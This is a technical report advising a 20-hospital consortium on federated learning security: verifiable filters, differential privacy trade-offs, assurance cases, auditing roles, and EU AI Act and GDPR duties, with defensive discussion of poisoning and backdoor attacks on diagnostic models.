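A cosine involves a division and a square root, which are awkward to prove with whole numbers. The protocol therefore squares the condition. For a sum $s$, a rescaled update $u_i$ and a threshold $\tau$, the server proves whether

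$$(s \cdot u_i)^2 \ge \tau^2 \lVert s \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad s \cdot u_i \ge 0 .$$

For hospital C, the squared product is 7.49, which is above the limit of 5.54. For hospital D, it is 3.81, which is below the limit, so the filter rejects the update. The condition on the sign is necessary because an update pointing in the opposite direction could also have a large squared product.

The server commits to a 1 for each accepted update and a 0 for each rejected one, and proves that each hidden bit is correct. It multiplies every update by its bit, so the rejected ones drop out of the total. It must then divide by the number of accepted updates, $m$, without revealing that number. For a total $S$ and a rounded average $z$, it proves that

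$$-m \le 2(mz - S) \le m .$$

If three accepted updates add up to 10, the rounded average is 3. The middle expression is then −2, which lies between −3 and 3.

The other hospitals don't learn whose updates the filter rejected or how many it rejected. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide this partly because attackers could use it to keep their updates just inside the threshold. An attacker could still look for signs of its own change in the next model. The verifier constructs the statement to be proved from all the signed submissions for the round, so the contractor can't leave out a hospital undetected.

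The hospitals would need to close two gaps. First, if the contractor colludes with a hospital, it could accept an update that the hospital had not rescaled properly. An optional extension prevents this by having each client prove that its rescaled update has the right length. Second, the filter checks only direction, but the average restores each accepted update's original length. The protocol limits that length only through the range of numbers that the proofs can handle. At a threshold of 0.903, the setting in the timing tests, the part of an accepted update perpendicular to the reference can be up to 43% of the update's length. An attacker could put a backdoor in this part and multiply the whole update by 100 without changing its cosine. The hospitals should therefore add a proof that each update's original length is below a limit.

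The hospitals should also check whether the filter compares weights or updates, because the paper describes the clients' inputs both ways. They should compare updates, since the full weight vectors of models that started the round from the same parameters may point in almost the same direction even if one client's training was malicious.

### What the tests of the provable filter cover

The experiments used images of handwritten characters, tweets and artificial data. Between 10% and 40% of clients were malicious, and they used six kinds of attack. The table shows the average loss of accuracy compared with plain averaging when nobody attacked, so 0.027 means a loss of 2.7 percentage points.

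| Defence | Characters | Tweets | Artificial data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable filter | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| FLAegis, its unverifiable predecessor | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Median | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.028 |

With a provable filter, the result was therefore about 0.9 percentage points worse than FLAegis's. The provable filter's average is slightly better than the median's, but only because of the handwritten-character dataset. The median did better on the other two datasets.

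Lesaignoux and colleagues also report detection accuracy, the share of clients that the filter classified correctly as honest or malicious. On the handwritten characters, the filter classified every client correctly under five of the six attacks. In the sixth, Min-sum, malicious clients push their updates as far as they can while keeping the total distance to other updates within a normal range. Detection accuracy under Min-sum fell from about 0.91 when 10% of clients were malicious to about 0.81 when 40% were.

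For the hospitals, 0.91 is the more worrying figure. They expect two attackers among 20, so a filter that accepted everyone would be right about 18 of the 20, a detection accuracy of 0.90. The hospitals should ask what share of malicious updates the filter caught and what share of honest ones it rejected. According to the appendix, the method "struggles more" on the artificial data under a related attack, Min-max, but the appendix gives no figure.

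None of the six attacks plants a backdoor with a trigger, so the results are not evidence of backdoor resistance. One attack assigns random wrong labels, and the other five are untargeted attacks on the updates. The appendix explains this choice by citing research that found untargeted attacks harder to detect than targeted ones, but Sun and colleagues argued the opposite in 2019. The proofs show only that the contractor ran the filter correctly, not that the filter stops backdoors.

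The time needed for the proofs looks acceptable for 20 hospitals. For a model with a million parameters and 100 clients, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 147 seconds to produce and 86 seconds to check. Over 50 rounds, that comes to about two hours of proving and 72 minutes of checking, and 20 clients should need less. The optional length check would add about 156 seconds per hospital per round.

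These figures are calculated, and the estimate of 108 seconds for a model a tenth of the size looks odd, because the time taken by the main proofs in the prototype was roughly proportional to model size. The hospitals should therefore run their own timing test. They would also have to store 20 million commitments per round. At about 30 bytes each, these take up 600 megabytes per round, or 30 gigabytes for the whole run.

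The larger obstacle is that the contractor could use gradient inversion to reconstruct training data from the updates it sees. The hospitals could require it to run the filter inside attested hardware, the approach SEAR took in 2021, but their privacy would then depend on hardware the contractor owns.

### Whether the conflict is fundamental

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* argues that the tension between security, privacy and verifiability is "architectural rather than fundamental". On this view, designers can divide the problem into parts, solve each with a specialised mechanism and connect the mechanisms through defined interfaces.

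The conflict between secure aggregation and filters is largely a matter of computational overhead, which better designs can reduce. In principle, secure multiparty computation can apply any filter to hidden updates, and zero-knowledge proofs can cover any calculation. The conflict between noise and filters is harder to reduce this way, because if every message a hospital sends must satisfy differential privacy, some information is lost before any filter is applied.

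Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved a lower bound on the resulting error. They consider $n$ clients with $m$ records each, of which up to $f$ are malicious, and a model with $d$ parameters. The server is honest but curious, so each honest client must protect its own records. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the training error is at least

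$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n} .$$

The left-hand term is due to privacy alone. The right-hand term is due to robustness alone, where $G$ measures how much the honest clients' data differ. The middle term is the extra amount added by having both.

The privacy term is $d/f$ times as large as the middle term, or 500,000 times as large for the hospitals, with a million parameters and two attackers. A federation that can tolerate the noise can therefore tolerate the combination too, if it uses a suitable aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues designed one that matches the bound for a class of well-behaved loss functions. The known guarantee for the median is worse by a factor of $d$, which would make the hospitals' middle term twice as large as their privacy term.

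Their rule selects the group of $n - f$ updates that varies least in its most variable direction. With two attackers among 20 hospitals, it must compare 190 groups of 18, and each requires a much more complicated calculation than a cosine. A rule that is nearly ideal for accuracy under noise may therefore be one of the most computationally demanding to prove.

For 20 clients with 1,000 records each, the theorem also requires an epsilon of at most about 0.015, far stricter than the hospitals' epsilon of 3. "Robust" here means that the model fits the honest clients' data almost as well as possible. A backdoor that responds only to rare inputs might barely affect this fit, so even an algorithm that reached the bound could fail to prevent one.

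Impossibility claims in this area can depend heavily on their assumptions. Allouah and colleagues mention an earlier conjecture that combining privacy and robustness was impractical because batch size would have to grow with model size. The conjecture relied on a definition of robustness that later research showed to be stricter than necessary.

The theorem also may not apply to a system with a different architecture. If the server is trusted and only the finished model must be private, Allouah and colleagues report that privacy and robustness reinforce each other. Both require limiting each participant's influence on the result. The hospitals could approximate a trusted server with secure multiparty computation that filters the hidden updates and adds noise once, at the end. This would avoid most of the noise but require more computation.

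*Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) builds on the same theorem and describes a trilemma between privacy, robustness and efficiency. The trilemma fits the systems described here better than the labels "architectural" or "fundamental", because cryptography can avoid much of the accuracy loss that noise would cause, but it needs more computation, more communication or more independent parties.

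Verification may also ease the conflict between privacy and robustness. Allouah and colleagues cite a result in which the two no longer interfere if attackers can corrupt their data only before the noise is added. A proof that each hospital drew its noise honestly would enforce this condition, so a malicious hospital could no longer disguise a deliberate change as noise. However, the result applies to a simpler setting where each client sends a single message, and nobody has shown that it holds for 50 rounds of training.

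The thesis also claims that its mechanisms can be combined without a new security analysis. The hospitals should not rely on this, because if one mechanism checks a hospital's training and another encrypts its update, someone still has to show that both apply to the same update. PROFILE's trade-off between leakage and detectability also remains in the proposed architecture.

With a single contractor, the most practical combination for the hospitals is secure aggregation, commitments that let them check the sum, a proof that each update is within a length limit, and fine-tuning on clean public scans. This combination tolerates two compromised hospitals better than EIFL does, and it hides individual updates from the contractor. Backdoor resistance would be its weakest part, and the hospitals would have to measure it with the complete system running. If they could hire a second independent operator,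 they could use stronger filters.

The table compares the main options.

| System | Are updates hidden from the server? | Can others verify the result? | Protection against poisoning | Who must be trusted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, EIFFeL | Yes | No | Limit on each update | A server that follows the protocol, according to *PRoVeFL* | A proof from every client in every round |
| BREA, ByzSecAgg | Yes | Not the main aim | Selection similar to Multi-Krum | Enough parties that do not collude | Distances between all pairs of hidden updates |
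| *PRoVeFL* | Yes | Yes | Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust and others | At least one of two or more servers | A second operator; up to 10 times faster than ELSA |
| PROFILE | Yes, within buckets | Only with a separate mechanism | Detection of 0.87 to 0.99 for non-adaptive attacks | Whoever can decrypt the data | Accuracy within 2 to 3 points of FLTrust |
| EIFL | Yes, and so is the sum | Yes, for the sum | None | All clients | 2.1 seconds per client per round for 20 clients and 100,000 parameters |
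| Provable filter of Lesaignoux and colleagues | No | Yes, including the filter | Cosine filter, not tested on triggers | The server, for privacy | Estimated 147 seconds to prove and 86 to check, for 100 clients and a million parameters |

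## Assembling the evidence into an assurance case

An assurance case is a document that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Safety engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants, where no single test can show that the whole system is safe. The hospitals are in a similar position, because their evidence ranges from mathematical proofs to failed attacks.

### The parts of a case

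The consortium wants to claim that nobody who holds the shared model can tell "with confidence" whether a patient's record was in the training data. A reviewer cannot check that wording, so the table states the claim numerically.

| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What is true of the system? | Someone with a 10% suspicion that a patient's records were in the training data can raise it to at most 69% by studying the shared models. |
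| Argument | Why does the evidence support the claim? | An epsilon of 3 gives this limit if the hospitals cap each patient's influence, add the agreed noise and stop after 50 rounds. |
| Evidence | What can a reviewer inspect? | The epsilon calculation, a code review, a privacy audit and a signed log of the rounds |
| Assumption | What does the argument take for granted? | No patient attended more than one hospital. |
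| Remaining doubt | What could still be wrong? | The audit may have missed an error in the software. |

If a patient attended two hospitals, contrary to the example's assumption, that patient has twice the intended influence, which raises epsilon from 3 to about 6.6. The 10% suspicion could then rise to almost 99%. The joint paper by the EDPS and the AEPD mentions a possible remedy, private set intersection, which finds the entries that several datasets share without exchanging the datasets. The hospitals could use it to find shared patients and halve each hospital's limit for those patients.

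A case should also list its defeaters, the facts that would invalidate an argument if discovered. If the hospitals write these down before training starts, they will know what to watch for afterwards.

### A case for the 20 hospitals

This case starts from the combination already chosen for a single contractor (secure aggregation, commitments, a length limit and fine-tuning) and adds patient-level differential privacy and attested hardware at each hospital. In each round, every hospital takes one training step on all its data, as the epsilon calculation requires. All results are invented.

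| Claim | Method | Invented result | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor cannot reconstruct a patient's record | Secure aggregation of at least 18 updates, with noise from every hospital | A proof covers a malicious server; attacks on simulated sums recovered none of 300 records | At most two hospitals help the contractor | The contractor obtains the sum of a smaller group |
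| The shared models reveal little about whether a patient took part | Patient-level differential privacy | Epsilon of 3 at a delta of one in a million; the audit's lower bound is 0.9 | Each patient attended one hospital | A coding error lets some patients exceed the limit |
| Every hospital ran the agreed training | Attested hardware at each hospital | All 1,000 statements are valid | Nobody has extracted the hardware's signing keys | A practical attack on that processor |
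| The contractor averaged all 20 updates and sent everyone the same model | Commitments, a fixed list of members and comparison of hashes | All 50 rounds pass | Nobody knows the secret relation between the commitment bases | Evidence that the developer chose the bases to create one |
| Two compromised hospitals cannot plant a backdoor | Length limit and fine-tuning | In two of 59 trial runs, the attack success rate exceeded 5% | Real attackers are no better than the tester | A stronger attack, or poisoned public scans |

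The result in the last row does not support its claim. Two failures in 59 runs give a 95% upper limit of about 10% for the share of training runs that fail. The hospitals could claim that, under the listed attacks, no more than about one training run in ten would produce a model with an attack success rate above 5%. If they consider that too high, they need a better defence.

The fourth claim needs an extra check. The commitments show that the contractor added up the updates correctly, but the contractor could still add a backdoor when it fine-tunes the model afterwards. The scans used for fine-tuning are public, so every hospital can repeat that step with the same software and settings and compare the results.

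The claims also depend on one another. The epsilon of 3 holds only if the hospitals add their noise, and the evidence that they did comes from the attested hardware. An attack on the hardware would therefore weaken two claims. A single trust score like FederatedTrust's would not show this connection.

### Contradictions a reviewer should catch

Suppose a vendor's privacy chapter says the server sees only sums of updates, while its security chapter says the server runs FLAME to discard suspicious updates. The ordinary version of FLAME compares individual updates, so at least one of the chapters must be wrong or incomplete, even if both cite good research.

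A vendor could easily make this mistake by following official advice. The EDPS and AEPD paper suggests that servers check local updates for statistical anomalies to detect poisoning, but it also recommends secure aggregation to limit what the server sees. One of its methods for judging data quality also requires access to a single client's model, which is added to the shared model to measure whether predictions improve. The paper does not explain how to combine these measures.

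A reviewer can find such contradictions by tracing one update from the hospital to the finished model and recording who can read it at each step. The vendor must then admit that the server sees updates, run the filter on updates that stay hidden from the server, or replace the filter with a defence that needs only the sum of the updates.

Other contradictions are harder to see because they concern settings:

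- The epsilon calculation assumes one training step per round. A leakage test in which hospitals took 100 steps would describe a different system, probably one that is harder to attack.
- Each hospital's share of the noise is about 2.6 times as long as its longest permitted update. If the length limit applied after the noise, it would have to be nearly three times as high. A compromised hospital could leave out its noise and use all that room for a backdoor. The limit must therefore apply before the noise, with separate evidence that the noise is honest.
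- If the contractor repeats three rounds after a fault and the hospitals receive the results, they have seen 53 models. Epsilon is then about 3.1, even if the final report counts only 50 rounds.

### Who can produce the evidence

Some evidence can be checked using only the public record of the training. In their framework for policy-compliant federated learning, George and colleagues define an auditor as anyone who holds the recorded public messages of a round and can repeat the checks later. The auditor could be an internal auditor, a supervisory authority or a notified body (an organisation that a government has designated to assess products), and does not need access to private records or models for these checks.

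Testing for leaks and backdoors requires much more access, and checking whether the records are true requires a visit to the hospital.

| Item | Who produces it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol proof and origin of the commitment bases | Developer, with review by an outside cryptographer | Design and source code |
| Epsilon calculation | Developer; an auditor can repeat it | Settings and log of rounds |
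| Dataset commitments and grouping of records by patient | Each hospital | Its own records |
| Attestation statements, commitments and sums | Hospitals and contractor, during training | Public record only, for an auditor who checks them |
| Leakage test, privacy audit and backdoor test | Outside auditor | Complete software, trial models and representative scans |
| Check that scans and labels are genuine | Doctors from another hospital, or an auditor on site | A sample of patient records |

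The auditor can run the tests inside a hospital so the scans never leave it. The developer should help set up the software but should not learn which attacks the auditor has kept for the final test.

*Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Machine Learning* (Roszel, 2024) proposes a shared test environment for developers and regulators. Both can access its aggregator, datasheet and dashboard, while each institution trains on its own data. An auditor would then not have to assemble the record afterwards. But whoever operates the aggregator might see each institution's updates, so the environment would need the same secure aggregation as the real system.

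A notified body's designation does not show that the body can assess federated learning. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists codes for the types of AI system that such a body may assess. They include one for machine learning that processes images and video, but none for federated training or cryptographic proofs. The hospitals should ask who on the assessment team can review federated training and cryptographic proofs.

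### Changes that require a new check

An assurance case describes one version of a system. The hospitals should record which evidence each change would invalidate.

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New members | Secret-sharing threshold, minimum group size, noise shares, and tests that depend on how patients are divided |
| New architecture | Leakage, accuracy and backdoor tests, and verification of the finished model |
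| Changed clipping limit | Epsilon calculation, privacy audit and backdoor test |
| Hardware vulnerability | Attestation statements, and every claim that relies on them |
| More rounds or more local steps | Epsilon calculation, leakage test and backdoor test |
| New public scans for fine-tuning | Check of their origin and labels, and backdoor test |
| New published attack | The test that the attack might have passed unnoticed |

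Even a small change in membership can violate a proof's conditions. The secret-sharing threshold of 12 is high enough for 20 hospitals with two compromised members, but if two more hospitals join, the threshold must rise to 13.

Doubling the clipping limit on each patient's influence without increasing the noise weakens privacy as much as halving the noise would. Raising the limit on each hospital's update also makes it easier for a compromised hospital to insert a backdoor.

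A new architecture does not affect the proof of secure aggregation, which applies to any list of numbers. But quadrupling the number of parameters doubles the norm of the noise relative to the maximum norm allowed for an update, so the old accuracy results no longer apply.

A newly published hardware vulnerability can weaken evidence already collected, because an attacker may have known how to extract signing keys months earlier. If the attack requires physical access, a hospital with a locked server room and a reliable entry log might still be able to defend its earlier signed statements. A remote attack would leave the consortium with little evidence that its members trained as agreed or added their noise.

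### Legal duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the hospitals. George and colleagues point out that it requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, which include data minimisation and security. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that proposed amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

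The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, developers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act does not define what level is appropriate. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, it also leaves measurement methods to benchmarks, which the Commission is to encourage others to develop.

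Article 15 lists data poisoning, model poisoning and confidentiality attacks among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. But the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". A malicious update from a hospital does not clearly fit that description, although the EDPS and AEPD paper uses "model poisoning" for such updates. The hospitals should cover malicious updates anyway, because the Act's list of measures is not exhaustive and its general robustness requirement still applies.

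In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include medical devices.

The hospitals' diagnostic model would probably fall under the later date, because the Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it requires third-party assessment. If the consortium puts the model into service before that date, the duties will apply only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, which could matter to public hospitals.

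Further changes are possible. The new regulation lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices to the part of Annex I where product law, rather than the AI Act itself, sets the detailed requirements. The July regulation moved only machinery. *Position paper AI Omnibus and MDR revision*, from BVMed, a German medical technology association, supports the December proposal. In September 2026, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies was still warning against an exit for medical devices, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

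The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2510010039*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticizes the Act for not defining precisely which changes count. The hospitals can reduce this uncertainty by describing in advance the changes they expect, such as adding up to five members, and the tests each would trigger. They would still need to follow medical device law's separate rules on changes.

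### Guidance and voluntary standards

The EDPS and AEPD paper is a factual description and does not state an EDPS policy position. It advises organisations to assess, case by case, whether someone could extract personal data from the updates or the finished model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). The 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle. The hospitals could use its terms to list the attacks they tested, which would make gaps easier to spot. But even a complete list of attack types would not be evidence that a defence stops any of them.

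ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Certification is voluntary unless a contract requires it. A certificate would be useful evidence that the contractor has a process for handling a hardware vulnerability, but not that it averaged the updates correctly in any particular training round.

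The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, includes items on whether a developer has documented a system's accuracy and error rates and completed robustness tests. A system could get a "yes" on those items even if the test results were poor.

| Text | Status for the hospitals in October 2026 | Limit on epsilon or attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Duty, already applies | None |
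| AI Act, Article 15 | Duty, probably from 2 August 2028 | None |
| EDPS and AEPD paper | Description and advice | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard with certification | None |

The consortium therefore has to set its own limits. It should set them before it sees any results and write down its reasons, including the harm that a wrong diagnosis or an exposed record could cause.

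### Evidence from a real health federation

*Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the largest medical federations. Seventy-one institutions on six continents trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using scans of 6,314 patients. The model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target, and 23% better at outlining the tumour's full extent.

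This is good evidence that federated training improved the model, but it supports the hospitals' five kinds of claim much less well.

| Claim | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| The server cannot reconstruct records | Encrypted connections and attested hardware, but no leakage test |
| The model reveals little about who took part | No epsilon; the paper names differential privacy as a possible protection |
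| Sites trained as agreed | Mainly trust between sites that knew each other |
| The server averaged correctly | No proof of the average that an outsider could check |
| Compromised sites cannot plant a backdoor | The paper names poisoned updates as a threat but reports no attack success rate |

Pati and colleagues acknowledged this. They described the federation as a network of trusted sites that had authenticated each other through personal communication, and they considered the protections sufficient for that setting. The hospitals cannot rely on the same argument because they assume an intruder may control two of their members.

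Google's Spanish-language keyboard model has stronger published evidence of privacy because its developers reported the parameters of a formal guarantee for each user. A medical federation could publish the same information without exposing any patient.
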